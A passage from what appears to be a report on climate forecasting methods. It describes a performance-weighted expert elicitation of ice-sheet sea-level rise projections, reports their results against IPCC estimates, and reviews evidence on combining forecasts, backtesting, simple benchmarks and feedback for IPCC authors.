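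1. They recruited 22 active ice-sheet researchers, 13 for a two-day workshop in Washington and nine for one near London. Another nine declined or could not come.
2. The experts discussed the questions together but answered them alone. For each quantity they gave a middle estimate and a 90% range.
3. Sixteen of the questions were tests whose answers the organisers could check. A test question in an earlier study asked how much ice Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009–2010.
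4. The main questions covered snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, with warming of 2°C or 5°C by 2100.
5. The experts also estimated how often extremes would occur together, such as very fast ice flow and very heavy melting in Greenland. Allowing for this raised the estimates by roughly 15%.
6. On the second day, they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers. Few did.

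Each expert received two scores on the 16 test questions. The accuracy score measures how well the expert's stated probabilities matched the true answers, about 14 of which should fall inside the 90% ranges. The other score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight was proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score was below 0.01. A well-calibrated expert would score that low less than 1% of the time.

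The standard formula for the accuracy score allows a fair number of misses. An expert whose ranges miss six of the 16 answers, with three above and three below, scores about 0.04 and still receives weight. An expert who misses eight, with four above and four below, scores about 0.001 and receives none. Yet only eight of the 22 experts received any weight. Bamber and colleagues had set aside the answers of two others, who misunderstood definitions in the questions.

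| Rise by 2100 | Warming of 2°C | Warming of 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| From ice sheets, middle estimate | 26 cm | 51 cm |
| From ice sheets, 90% range | 3–81 cm | 7–178 cm |
| From all causes, middle estimate | 69 cm | 111 cm |
| From all causes, 90% range | 36–126 cm | 62–238 cm |

AR5 gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise under its highest scenario. In a later study, the top of the experts' likely range for similar warming was 94 cm. AR6 used this study in its low-confidence estimate of sea-level rise close to 2 metres.

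The method gives planners probabilities for extreme outcomes that a "likely" range leaves out. It also preserves disagreement that a negotiated text might hide. For example, seven experts attributed the recent loss of ice from West Antarctica mostly to natural variability, seven put more weight on outside causes such as human influence, and eight considered the two equally important.

The choice of weights can greatly change the answer. When researchers extended an earlier ice-sheet study, equal weights for all nine experts gave an average rise of 62 cm with 3°C of warming. Weighting by test results left only two experts and gave 34 cm. In many other expert panels, the weighted combination has also done better on test questions held back from the scoring, which supports using it. But an expert who is accurate about Icelandic glaciers may not be accurate about a collapse in Antarctica. *Characterizing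 uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* similarly argues that experts are hard to calibrate on poorly understood processes that nobody has observed.

### Practices with evidence behind them

Fildes and Kourentzes' results support combining different kinds of forecast. The average of their statistical methods was the most accurate over the longest period, but not over either shorter one. Adding the trend forecast to the Hadley Centre model's forecast reduced the typical error by 18%. They fitted that combination to the same 16 years they tested it on, so the gain in a real forecast would probably be smaller. AR6 similarly combined several observational constraints with a simple climate model.

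They also recommend repeated tests from past starting dates. Modellers would tune a model using only the data up to, say, 1980, forecast the next 20 years, then move the starting date forward and repeat. This takes a lot of computing for a full climate model, but the Hadley Centre's runs show that a version of it is practical for ten-year forecasts. Starting those runs from observed conditions made the forecasts substantially better.

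The evidence for Green and Armstrong's advice to keep methods simple is mixed. They cite a 2007 comparison in which a very simple model predicted El Niño three months ahead better than 11 complex ones. But the Hadley Centre model beat every simple method over one to four years. Simple methods are therefore more useful as a benchmark for complex models than as a replacement for them. Hausfather and colleagues used "no change" as a benchmark in this way when they scored the old projections.

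Feedback is the hardest of these practices for the IPCC to adopt. Most of Working Group I's authors in AR6 were new to the IPCC, so the people who gave a probability in one report often don't work on the next, where they could learn from it. Test questions like those in the ice-sheet study would give authors some feedback within days, before they graded anything.
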